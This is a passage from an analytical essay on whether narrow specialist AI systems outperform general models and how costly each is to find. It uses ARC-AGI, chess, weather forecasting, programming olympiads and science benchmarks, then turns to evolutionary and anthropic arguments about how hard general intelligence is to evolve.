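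3. Do both of these three times in all, which makes one round of improvement.
4. Run up to 16 rounds, each starting from the y and z that the last one produced.

The network uses the same two layers throughout. One round passes through 3 × 7 × 2 = 42 layers, counting repeats, and 16 rounds pass through 672. A network of that depth that reused no layers would need more than 2 billion parameters. Training scores the answer after every round, so the network learns to improve whatever answer it is given.

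Repetition helped greatly on Sudoku. After training on 1,000 very hard puzzles and reshuffled copies of them, a 5-million-parameter version solved 87.4% of 423,000 new ones. A 27-million-parameter network that answered in a single pass solved none. Doubling the layers, with fewer repetitions to compensate, lowered accuracy to 79.5%. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that bigger networks overfit when there is so little data, but has no theory to explain why repetition works so well.

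On ARC-AGI, TRM beat most of the language models in the comparison.

| Model | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRM | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| o3-mini, high setting | not given | 34.5% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not given | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| Grok 4 | 1.7 trillion | 66.7% | 16.0% |

Grok 4 was well ahead, and a purpose-built system around it reached 79.6% and 29.4%.

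### Where the rule is stored

TRM trained on the ARC puzzles, plus 160 from a related collection called ConceptARC. The training data included the example pairs from the test puzzles, but not the answers TRM would have to give. Each puzzle also appeared in about 1,000 altered versions, with the colours swapped or the grid turned, flipped or shifted. Every version had its own label, a list of 512 adjustable numbers.

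These labels cover 960 puzzles in 1,000 versions each and hold about 490 million numbers, 70 times as many as the network. They are easy to overlook when people call the model tiny.

Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (December 2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, tested what the labels do. A released copy of TRM that had solved 40% of 400 puzzles solved none when they replaced each puzzle's label with a wrong one or a blank one.

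That result follows from TRM's design. When TRM answers, it receives the new grid and the label but not the example pairs, so anything it has learned about that particular puzzle's rule must be in the label, which training adjusted to fit the examples. Roye-Azar and colleagues suggest that the label works like a key that retrieves a small program for the puzzle, which the network then runs, but they didn't look inside the network to check. They also point out that this isn't cheating in the usual sense, because the model never trained on the test answers.

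The 40% score also depends on repeated attempts. The network answers all 1,000 versions of a puzzle, and the most common answer is used. With one attempt at the original puzzle, it scored 29.25%. Repeated revision added little on these puzzles, since accuracy was already 38.25% after the first step and levelled off at 40.5%. Training with many steps may still have helped the network learn a good first answer, and the result covers only one copy of the model on one benchmark. On Sudoku, retraining with fewer repetitions made performance substantially worse.

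The evidence about the altered versions is thinner. Roye-Azar and colleagues trained one model with them and one without, but stopped after 0.3% of the normal training. With 1,000 tries per puzzle, the model trained with them found the right answer for 1.63% of puzzles and the other for 0.38%, a difference of about five puzzles.

### A narrow network from a broader recipe

A trained TRM network is narrow, because it can't attempt a new ARC puzzle until someone creates a label for the puzzle and trains the network on its examples. The method for producing these networks is broader, since it also worked on Sudoku and on finding paths through mazes. But each task needed its own training run, and the designs differed slightly. Networks using the type of layer that worked best on Sudoku scored 0% on the mazes and 29.6% on ARC-AGI-1.

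The answer changes if the training procedure counts as part of the system. CompressARC won third place in the 2025 paper awards. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reports that it trains on one puzzle at a time, with no earlier training or outside data, and solves roughly 20–34% of ARC-AGI-1. Each network is about as narrow as possible, but the procedure can be run on any puzzle in the format, so the network and trainer together are a modest general solver for ARC.

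The cost of finding a system and the cost of running it then become hard to separate. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer that starts from random weights and trains on the test puzzles' examples for an hour and a half on a single consumer graphics card. It matches TRM's score. The 67 cents includes training and works out to less than a fifth of a cent for each of the 400 test puzzles. TRM took about three days on four much more powerful chips, or 288 chip-hours. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $576, about 860 times as much. Both systems require more training for each new batch of puzzles, so moving to a new task is the main expense.

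### The ARC scores in December 2026

Large language models have since overtaken TRM. In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at $11.64 per task and 54.2% on ARC-AGI-2 at $15.72 per task. A year later, ARC-AGI-2 was close to solved as well. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the contest's private puzzles, with a best score of 91.25%. The previous year's winning score was 24%, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) puts its cost at $0.20 per task.

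Contest entries can spend at most $50 on computation for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents per task, according to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*. A general model can now fit on hardware of this class. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, compressed an open language model with 176 billion parameters to run on four modest graphics chips, and scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2.

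Models trained from scratch have improved more slowly. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) raised TRM's scores to 50.0% and 8.3%. It also cites a related model, URM, that reached 53.8% and 16.0% with twice as many blocks of layers and twice as many passes through the training data. Differences like these make it hard to tell whether a higher score comes from a better design or a longer training run, which is why *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026) recommends that developers compare models under fixed budgets. The best from-scratch result that Faisal mentions is 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard, from a model with 76 million parameters. That is more than four times TRM's score, although on a different set of puzzles, and well under half of the leading entries' scores.

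ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaces the grids with small games that have no instructions. The player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal. Faisal gives these scores for frontier models:

| Model | Standard set-up | With the developer's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

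In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapter also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves. Scores differ so much between the columns that quoting a single score for any of these models makes little sense.

The cost is much higher than for the contest entries. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that an earlier Astra model scored 62.7% on the whole test for $26,098 in the standard set-up, and 99.9% for $18,817 with the adapter. The standard run used the highest reasoning setting. At the medium setting, it cost $48,090 and scored far lower, because the model took more moves to finish the games. At the highest setting, the model needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels.

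A model like TRM would be hard to apply to this test because it learns a puzzle's rule by training on worked examples, and an unfamiliar game has none until somebody plays it.

### Chess

Specialists have kept their lead far longer in chess. Stockfish, which runs on a phone, is even stronger than the dedicated chess network that outrated the general model o3 by nearly 1,900 points. It is rated above 3,600 on lists where chess programs play one another. The highest rating any human has held is 2,882, though the two ratings aren't directly comparable because they come from separate pools of players.

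A rough calculation gives an idea of the difference in computation. A transformer does about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it processes. The chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained to imitate Stockfish has 270 million parameters and reads about 80 tokens for each legal move. With 30 legal moves, that is

2 × 270 million × 80 × 30 ≈ 1.3 × 10¹² operations

Developers of frontier models rarely publish the equivalent figures. A hypothetical general model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning before it moves would do 10¹⁵ operations, nearly 800 times as many. Most of those operations would involve parameters that the model also uses for law, cooking and other subjects.

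A general model with access to a computer can instead run Stockfish and pass on its moves. It then plays as well as Stockfish, and the added computation is a few tokens per move.

DeepMind's AlphaZero, from 2018, is the clearest example of a general training method producing narrow players. It started with random weights and only the rules of the game, and learned by playing against itself. The same algorithm and basic network design mastered chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go. Training for chess took nine hours, with 5,000 specialised chips generating 44 million games. In a 1,000-game match against a contemporary version of the chess engine Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6, though it examined only about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million.

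However, each run produced a separate network. The chess network can't take a Go position as input, because it expects a board of 8 by 8 squares and Go uses 19 by 19 points. AlphaZero is therefore general as an algorithm, but each network it trained was narrow. This is what we would expect if search on a fixed task returns narrow systems, since the score for chess didn't reward being able to play Go.

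### Weather forecasting

Dedicated networks have done very well at weather forecasting. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, has about 37 million parameters. It takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, predicts the state six hours ahead, then uses that prediction as input for the next step. Forty steps make a ten-day forecast, which takes under a minute on one chip. GraphCast was more accurate than the leading conventional forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures. In 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which produces that conventional forecast, began running its own learned model alongside it.

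Here a narrow system beat a physics-based simulation, which is also narrow. This doesn't show that a specialist beats a general AI system with the same data and computation, because nobody ran that comparison. The specialist leads partly because it has no general competitor, since a language model has no obvious way to take in the temperature, wind and humidity at a million points on the globe at several dozen heights, other than by calling a program like GraphCast.

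### What the strong specialists had to work with

In chess, the rules never change, a program can generate as many games as it needs, and every game ends in a clear result. Weather forecasting has weaker versions of the same advantages. The physics is fixed, GraphCast had 39 years of records to train on, and every forecast can be compared with the actual weather.

ARC has a clear score, but each puzzle has its own rules and only two or three examples. TRM was trained on 1,000 generated versions of each puzzle to make up for this, and even then the specialists fell behind once general models improved. This also fits the cost model, in which specialists are worthwhile when one task comes up many times, whereas each ARC puzzle only needs to be solved once.

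People also did much of the searching. TRM simplifies an earlier system, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which had 27 million parameters and scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1. Jolicoeur-Martineau tried different numbers of layers, repetitions and working variables, and lists several ideas that failed. One was to split the network into parts that handle different inputs, which is standard in large language models but made TRM much worse. The 288 chip-hours cover the final training run for ARC but none of these trials.

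Contests make this hidden search easier to measure. *ARC Prize 2025* reports 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams. If every entry had used its full $50 of computation, the total would have been about $758,000 to find one winner that runs for $50. Faisal reports 98,208 entries across two contests in 2026. Frieder attributes a top-ranked score to many complementary design and training choices rather than to any single component, as one would expect from a long search by trial and error.

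Stockfish came from a similar process. Volunteers have been proposing changes to it since 2008, and a public testing system plays each new version against the old one, often for tens of thousands of games, before the developers accept it. This is a search in the full sense, with people generating the candidates. GraphCast depends on human work in another way. The European Centre produced the 39 years of records that the network learned from by combining observations with its own physical model, so decades of conventional forecasting went into the data.

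People can even do most of the work in advance by supplying the concepts a solver needs. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes an ARC solver with no neural network. It searches for short programs that reproduce the example grids, guided by pattern-matchers its designers supplied for basic concepts. It scores 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, more than TRM, and uses 30 seconds of CPU time per task, at a cost of $0.000035. That cost doesn't include the time the two designers spent choosing the concepts.

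## Specialists made from general models

Developers make most specialist language models by training a general model further on one subject, rather than starting from random parameters. The specialist therefore begins with what the general model has already learned, and it often beats that model. It is less certain whether it also beats the best general model of the day. In programming contests from 2024 to 2026, the results of that comparison vary with the number of attempts a system gets.

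### A hand-built way to choose answers

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a programming contest for secondary-school students. Contestants get six problems over two five-hour sessions. Each problem is worth 100 points, divided among several subtasks. A contestant can submit up to 50 programs per problem and keeps the best score on each subtask.

OpenAI ran a system called o1-ioi under these rules in 2024. As OpenAI (2025) explains in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, its developers started from o1, a general model trained to reason at length before it answers, and gave it more reinforcement learning on hard programming problems. They also built a procedure for choosing what to submit:

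1. Split each problem into its subtasks and have the model write 10,000 programs for each one.
2. Have the model write 256 random test inputs for each subtask, and group together the programs that give the same output on all of them.
3. Rank the groups by how their programs do on the public tests, on the model's own tests and on a learned estimate of quality.
4. Submit programs from the best groups, starting with the hardest subtask, until the 50 submissions run out.

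The developers tuned the ranking on problems from earlier IOIs, so the procedure was specific to this contest. Using it, o1-ioi scored 213 out of 600, around the middle of the field. Fifty programs picked at random would have scored 156 on average. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem and dropped the selection procedure, the score rose to 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The model could already write programs good enough for a gold medal, but the procedure often failed to select them.

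OpenAI later gave the same six problems to o3, its next reasoning model, again with 50 submissions each. The model wrote 1,024 programs for each whole problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation to generate. Nobody split the problems into subtasks or built a ranking. o3 scored 395.64. During training, it had learned to check its own work. When an answer is hard to verify, it often writes a second, slower but simpler program and compares the two programs' outputs on small cases.

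This comparison does not isolate the effect of the two methods, because o3 also had more reinforcement learning than o1-ioi, and the version tested on the IOI problems had newer training data. Ratings on Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests, separate some of these effects.

| System | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 |
| o1-ioi, also rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 |
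| o1-ioi, full selection procedure | 2214 |
| o3 | 2724 |

The extra coding training added 134 points and the selection procedure another 407. Together they put o1-ioi 541 points above o1, but o3 scored 1,051 points above o1 without any hand-built procedure for contests.

### Extra training and repeated refinement

Researchers at NVIDIA have built some very good contest-specific systems since o3, although o3 had made such systems look like a poor investment. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, started with Nemotron 3 Nano, an open model with 30 billion parameters, of which it uses about 3 billion for each token. The model scored 130 on the IOI 2025 problems with one attempt per problem.

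They collected 22,000 contest problems and had a stronger general model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, write 1.2 million worked solutions. Training the small model to imitate these solutions raised its score to 280. Reinforcement learning that rewarded programs for passing every test then raised it only to 291. Reinforcement learning on the original model, without the imitation training, added about 19 points. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from imitating the general model's solutions.

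After this training, the specialised model, Nano-CC, scored higher with one attempt at each problem than the original model did with 200. The original model scored 272, even counting its best result on every subtask.

To make good use of the 50 submissions, they added a procedure called GenCorrect. Each round has four steps:

1. Write up to 200 programs for the problem.
2. Choose 10 that differ from one another as much as possible.
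3. Submit them and record how many points each earns on each subtask.
4. Give the model three useful programs from the rounds so far, along with the best subtask scores, and start the next round.

Nano-CC averaged 361 points after one round and 468 after five, which use up the 50 submissions. A gold medal needed 438.3. The same procedure took Ultra-CC, a specialised version of the much larger Nemotron 3 Ultra, from 344 points to 502.

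With a single attempt, the ranking is quite different. The table gives the percentage of points earned at the IOI and the percentage of problems solved in the 2025 ICPC world finals (a contest for university teams) and LiveCodeBench Pro (a collection of contest problems).

| Model | IOI 2025 | ICPC 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 (general) | 66.0 | 65.7 | 83.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (general) | 55.3 | 65.8 | 69.5 |
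| Ultra-CC (specialised) | 50.7 | 57.4 | 74.5 |
| Nano-CC (specialised) | 48.5 | 51.0 | 71.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (general) | 45.5 | 54.0 | 72.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (general) | 21.7 | 16.9 | 17.6 |

GLM 5.2, a general model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scores higher than both specialists on all three tests. The specialists were trained on solutions from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and they score higher than it on LiveCodeBench Pro but lower on the other two tests.

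The small specialist still needs less computation to run, as the argument for narrow systems predicts. It roughly matches Nemotron 3 Ultra, which uses 55 billion parameters per token, about 18 times as many as the specialist.

### Beating the best human contestant

For the 2026 contest, Ficek and colleagues trained Nemotron 3 Ultra on solutions by GLM 5.2. The trained model scored 59.4% on the IOI 2025 problems with one attempt, compared with 66.0% for GLM 5.2. They then stored its parameters less precisely, which lowered the score by another 6.6 points but made the model 3.7 times as fast. This was worthwhile because the system relies on many attempts. In the last round, the system wrote 1,000 programs instead of 200, ran them on test inputs it had made, and submitted the 10 that did best.

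They ran the system during the contest, before the problems were public, without internet access and with the same time and submission limits as the contestants. It scored 535.4. People's Daily's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026) reports that the best of nearly 400 human contestants, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27. The run was unofficial, and the organisers did not supervise it.

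It also used far more computation than any contestant's laptop. Over five rounds, the system would write 1,800 programs per problem, or 10,800 in all. If its answers were as long as on the 2025 problems, that would be about 900 million tokens. The run used up to 760 of NVIDIA's most powerful chips.

The special last round may have made little difference. In five later runs with the standard version of GenCorrect, scores ranged from 495.0 to 545.8 and averaged 521.7, which is also above the best human score.

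### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton argued that general methods using growing computation, chiefly search and learning, eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge of a problem. The step from o1-ioi to o3 fits this argument well. For o1-ioi, OpenAI's developers worked out by hand how to test and choose programs, and o3, with more training, learned to do some of this itself.

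NVIDIA's results are hard to reconcile with the view that general methods always win and specialising is a waste of effort. GenCorrect, which was designed for contests that allow 50 submissions and report a score for each subtask, took a model from well short of a gold medal on single attempts to comfortably past the threshold. In the single-attempt table, however, GLM 5.2, a good general model, beat both specialists without any of this specialised work. Testing whether the specialised training was worth it for the 2026 contest would require giving GLM 5.2 the same five rounds and the same chips.

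A more defensible version is that a hand-built part is useful until a later model can do the same job. GenCorrect leaves more to the model than OpenAI's procedure did, because it shows the model the whole problem and lets it decide which subtasks to work on, whereas OpenAI's developers split each problem into subtasks themselves. GenCorrect also benefits from more computation, so Sutton could reasonably count much of it as a general method.

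Sutton's claim is also about methods, and a general method can produce narrow systems, as AlphaZero's did. So general systems could be hard to find even if his claim is entirely right.

### Science models against general ones

In contest programming, a computer can check every answer, which makes it easy to produce training data and to refine a solution. Most scientific questions cannot be checked this way, and on these the strongest general models have often beaten models specialised for science.

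*Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on 1,116 questions in chemistry, biology and materials science. The questions come with evidence, such as spectra, microscope images or tables of measurements, and the answer has to follow from it. The four science models averaged 25.0%, and the 24 general models averaged 37.3%. The best general model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 54.9%.

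The gap is weak evidence about specialisation. All four science models belong to one series, Intern, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, while the general group includes some of the strongest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Han, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison doesn't separate specialisation from differences in scale, training or settings. Few other science models were eligible, because the test requires a model that can read images.

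The Intern models are not narrow either. In *Intern-S1-Pro*, Zou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe one of the four, a trillion-parameter model they call a "Specializable Generalist". It scored 93.1% on a 2025 mathematics competition for school students. They use it as the general model in a comparison with Biology-Instruction, which its developers trained only for biological tasks such as predicting how stable a protein is.

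Intern-S1-Pro and the biology model learned from the same underlying biological data. Over 21 tasks, Intern-S1-Pro averaged 52.45 and the biology model averaged 39.24. Intern-S1-Pro did better on 17 tasks and worse on four. One of those four was assigning RNA molecules to families, where it scored 34.50 and the biology model scored 63.09. Two tasks account for nearly half of Intern-S1-Pro's overall lead. Without them, the averages are 50.0 and 42.2.

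Zou and colleagues credit their model's larger size and stronger general reasoning, but the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two. They also rewrote the training data in more fluent language, which may have helped.

The specialised data also mattered. On the same biological tasks, Gemini 3 Pro averaged 12.0 and GPT-5.2 10.2, although both were ahead of Intern-S1-Pro on tests of mathematics and coding. Long strings of DNA letters are rare in ordinary text, and a model that has seldom seen them can't make up for it by reasoning well. The best results came from combining a broad model with the specialist's data.

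Mixing scientific and general data directly can cause negative transfer, so Zou and colleagues began every scientific example with one kind of instruction and every general example with another. These instructions let the model distinguish the two kinds of data and, in effect, keep them separate.

### Comparisons at equal size

A fairer test compares a specialist with a general model of the same size, and ideally with the model it came from. Three studies outside programming allow this:

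- Lama, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models*, used 204 written questions from an American astronomy olympiad. Another language model graded the answers.
- Zhao, Yang and Jiang (2026), in *Enhancing Fitness Intelligence through Domain-Specific LLM Post-Training*, trained a series of models called FitOne for fitness coaching and tested them on professional certification exams.
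- Bonzi, Guiggi and colleagues (2025), in *CareMedEval dataset*, used 534 questions from French medical exams in which students have to judge the quality of a research article.

The table adds NVIDIA's models, with one attempt per problem. All scores are percentages.

| Test | General model | Specialist of the same size |
|---|---|---|
| Programming (IOI 2025) | Nemotron 3 Nano: 21.7 | Nano-CC: 48.5 |
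| Programming (IOI 2025) | Nemotron 3 Ultra: 45.5 | Ultra-CC: 50.7 |
| Fitness (exercise physiologist exam) | Qwen3-8B: 51.6 | FitOne-8B: 56.8 |
| Fitness (exercise physiologist exam) | Qwen3-32B: 69.9 | FitOne-32B: 76.4 |
| Astronomy | Llama 3.1 70B: 26.0 | AstroSage 70B: 33.3 |
| Medicine | Gemma 3 27B: 27 | MedGemma 27B: 28 |
| Medicine | Qwen3-8B: 19 | II-Medical-8B: 13 |

Specialised training usually helped, but the two large medical models scored almost the same, and the small medical specialist did significantly worse than the general model it came from. Judging a research article takes careful reading and some statistics, and more medical training may do little to improve either.

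The fitness results are the most consistent. Zhao and colleagues trained five Qwen3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, in the same three stages, and all five improved on both exams. FitOne-32B also did better overall than six larger general models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. But most of the six were the smaller, cheaper members of their families, so the result doesn't show that FitOne-32B would beat a frontier model.

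In astronomy, whether a specialist model outscores a general one depends on which general model it is compared with. AstroSage 8B scored 0.08 higher than Llama 3.1 8B, which is not tuned to follow instructions, but 0.02 lower than the older Llama 3 8B Instruct, which is. Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another astronomy model, AstroLLaMA, scored 0.04 lower than Llama 3 8B Instruct.

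The general model's release date matters at least as much. AstroSage 70B scored 0.33, and so did GPT-OSS 20B, a newer general model with less than a third as many parameters. GPT-5.5 scored 0.71. Lama and colleagues point out that none of the astronomy models were built from the strongest current general models, so a low score may be due to the starting model, its size or its training data. They suggest giving the astronomy training to a stronger open model, which would be a much better test.

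These three confounders (base model, scale and date) all tend to favour the frontier model when it is compared with a specialist. Specialising takes time, and the specialist keeps the limits of the model it started from while general models improve. A developer choosing a model today may not care why the general one is better. But comparisons at equal size are a better test of whether specialised training works, and in those it usually did.

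### Where the search effort goes

Developers commonly make a specialist by training a general model and then specialising it, and most of the effort usually goes into the general training. The fitness model FitOne, for example, was built on Qwen3, which had already been trained on about 36 trillion tokens. FitOne's first stage, which taught it the subject, added 30 billion tokens, some of them general text. That is less than 0.1% of Qwen3's total, and the later stages were smaller.

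Seto and colleagues use the formula D + K × D′ for the total training needed to make K specialists from one general model. With D at 36 trillion tokens and D′ at 30 billion, 100 specialists in different subjects would take 39 trillion tokens in all. Splitting that total evenly among 100 models trained from scratch would give each 390 billion tokens, about 1% of what Qwen3 had.

NVIDIA's two specialists show the value of starting from a more capable model. Nano-CC was trained to imitate 1.2 million solutions, in three passes, and then trained with reinforcement learning. Ultra-CC made one pass through 477,642 solutions, with no reinforcement learning for contest programming, and scored higher on all three tests. Each token takes about 18 times as much computation in the larger model, so if the solutions were equally long, specialising Ultra took more than twice as much computation as Nano's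 imitation training. But the larger model needed far fewer examples, because it already had much of the skill they could teach.

The general models DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM 5.2 also wrote the solutions that the specialists were trained to imitate, so part of the search for a contest programmer happened while other companies were training those general models.

Specialising a general model can take a lot of further training or search. Intern-S1-Pro had 6 trillion tokens of further training, including 270 billion tokens of newly written descriptions of scientific images. NVIDIA's 2026 system ran a large search over programs during the contest, scoring each program by the points it earned.

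Counting only the last stage of training makes a specialist built from a general model look much easier to find than it was, which matters for the argument that narrow systems are easier to find. A developer who starts from Qwen3 can find a good fitness model with little further training, but would first have to train the model on language if starting from random parameters. The Tiny Recursive Model was not built from a general model, but its puzzles required no knowledge of language.

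Specialists made this way mostly stay general. The first stage of training lowered FitOne-8B's average on general tests from 67.9 to 66.2, even though some of the training text was general, but the later stages raised it to 70.8. The finished model can still translate, write code and do mathematics. A developer who wants a narrow model, and the computation it should save, has to remove the other abilities by pruning or train a smaller model by distillation.

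## Evolution and human design as searches for general intelligence

Natural selection, a search that nobody designed, produced people, who can learn chess, cooking and law. Many writers have concluded that general intelligence can't be out of reach if a search this blind could find it.

### The evolutionary argument

The roboticist Hans Moravec compared artificial intelligence to flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that flight was possible long before people built aeroplanes, and human brains show that intelligence is possible. The philosopher David Chalmers similarly argued that evolution produced human intelligence by a mechanical process, and that if evolution can do that, people probably can too.

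In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) split the evolutionary argument for AI into two. The first, the argument from problem difficulty, is that evolution's success shows workable designs for intelligence aren't too rare, so good engineers should be able to find one by some method. The second, the argument from evolutionary algorithms, is more specific and holds that engineers could rerun something like natural selection on a fast enough computer. The first depends on some confidence that engineers search better than evolution does, and the second on an estimate of how much computing the rerun would take.

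Both arguments also assume that evolution didn't succeed by a fluke. Shulman and Bostrom describe two possibilities. A smooth path of small improvements may lead from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life may end up with something as intelligent as people. Or workable designs may be so rare that only 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life ever produces such intelligence.

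People would find that an intelligent species had evolved on their planet whether this was likely or unlikely, because planets where none evolved have nobody to notice. This is an *observation selection effect*. Similarly, someone who interviews only lottery winners will find that they all won, whatever the odds were.

### Two rules for reasoning about one's own existence

Whether human existence is evidence that intelligence evolves easily depends on a disputed philosophical question. Shulman and Bostrom explain it with an imaginary coin toss. If it lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. Each person knows the setup but can't see the others.

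Under the *Self-Sampling Assumption*, people should reason as if they were randomly chosen from all the observers in some group, such as all intelligent beings. Before they learn their room numbers, they should consider heads and tails equally likely. If they then learn that they are in one of the first ten rooms, they should consider heads 100 times as likely as tails, because everyone would be in those rooms after heads but only 1% would be after tails.

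Under the *Self-Indication Assumption*, people should also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. Tails then starts out 100 times as likely as heads, since it creates 100 times as many people. Learning that their room is one of the first ten makes the two equally likely.

Suppose that 10 million planets have life, and that intelligence evolves either on half of them or on one in a million. The first hypothesis gives 5 million civilisations and the second gives 10. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, they remain so under the Self-Sampling Assumption, because on either hypothesis all intelligent beings live on a planet where intelligence evolved. If all civilisations are the same size, the Self-Indication Assumption makes the first hypothesis, that intelligence evolves easily, 500,000 times as likely as the second.

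Under the Self-Indication Assumption, almost no other evidence could outweigh the case against intelligence evolving with odds of only 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Even if biological evidence made hard evolution a trillion trillion times more probable, someone who accepts the assumption should still bet heavily against it. However, if intelligence evolved very quickly and everywhere, few observers would find themselves on an old planet in an apparently empty galaxy. The assumption may therefore favour an intermediate level of difficulty, though it still rules out the extreme case.

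Shulman and Bostrom note that many people will find this argument too easy, because it draws a strong conclusion about biology from almost no biological facts. The same rule implies that anyone who gives even a tiny probability to there being infinitely many observers like themselves must become certain that there are. People who reject such conclusions have to look at what happened on Earth.

### Octopus, crow and elephant

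The selection effect guarantees only that observers will find intelligence among their own ancestors, so clever animals elsewhere in the tree of life are better evidence of how hard intelligence is to evolve.

The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, and they remember, signal to one another visually and use tools. The crow's line split from ours about 300 million years ago. Without training, a captive crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line split from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools, have some sense of number and recognise themselves in mirrors.

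Evolution therefore got from simple nervous systems to memory, learning and tool use several times, and this stretch of the path is unlikely to have needed extraordinary luck. Three gaps remain in the argument:

- All these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor. Neurons evolved only once, and that could have been the lucky step. Shulman and Bostrom compare eyes, which evolved separately in many lines but use proteins and control genes that were already present in a common ancestor.
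- An octopus brain may work in a way that can't be extended to human-level thought. A chess program beats people at chess, but nobody can turn it into a general system by making it bigger.
- No other animal has reached human level, so the last stretch may still be hard. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the first species to get there may prevent others from following. People have already taken over that role on Earth, and all other human species are extinct.

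### What the timing adds

The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the Sun will probably make it uninhabitable in a little over a billion years. The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that, because intelligence appeared so late in this period, it probably takes much longer to evolve on most planets than they stay habitable, and Earth was lucky. Nothing connects these two lengths of time, so one is probably much longer than the other. If intelligence usually evolved in much less time than a planet stays habitable, it should have appeared on Earth long ago.

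The same dates also limit how many lucky steps there can have been. The economist Robin Hanson imagined a person who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. On average the locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Nearly everyone fails, and we hear only about the successes. In one successful run the times were 0.005, 0.087, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. The two easy locks took less time than the others, but the three hard ones took about the same time as each other, even though the hardest takes on average a hundred times as long as the easiest of the three, because anyone who finishes within the hour must have picked all of them quickly.

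Hard steps in evolution should behave in the same way. A step is "hard" here if it would normally take longer than the planet stays habitable. If intelligence needs n such steps in sequence, and they were all completed within a habitable period T, the chance that they were completed by an earlier time t is

(t/T)ⁿ

With t at 4.4 billion years and T at 5.5 billion, t/T is 0.8.

| Number of hard steps | Chance of finishing as early as on Earth |
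|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 20 | 1% |
| 100 | 1 in 5 billion |

So human evolution probably didn't depend on dozens of hard steps. Two hard steps are also unlikely to fall close together. If there were five and the last came in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, the chance that another fell in that period is about 0.5%.

But the table doesn't show how hard each step was, because a step with a chance of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ would leave the same dates as one with a chance of 1 in 10. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the Self-Sampling Assumption gives the evolutionary argument moderate support at most, mainly for the period after nervous systems appeared. That period matters most to engineers, who don't have to invent cells or metabolism, although it would matter less if the first neurons contained a mechanism that nobody yet understands.

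### An easy module and a hard one

*Computation complexity of AGI design*, an essay on an online forum, defends the pessimistic view. It conjectures that the time needed to find a highly intelligent program grows exponentially with the program's length. If that is right, evolution couldn't have found one in the normal way. It must have been lucky, and people are here to see the result only because it was.

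The obvious place for this theory's hard step is between chimpanzees and people, but a single lucky accident is unlikely to have produced all the changes that occurred in that short time. The essay therefore divides intelligence into an easy module, E, which improves through ordinary selection, and a hard module, H, which contains most of the complexity and is useless until complete. In its account, E worked with a crude substitute that handled many cases in a narrow range until H appeared by chance in a chimp-like ancestor. Ordinary selection then quickly adapted E to use H.

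Rough arithmetic shows how much luck this would take. Shulman and Bostrom cite an estimate that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have lived on Earth. If each had tried a different random version of H, the search could be expected to find a module of about 100 to 133 bits. Finding a 200-bit module this way would take more than 10²⁰ Earths, even on the higher estimate.

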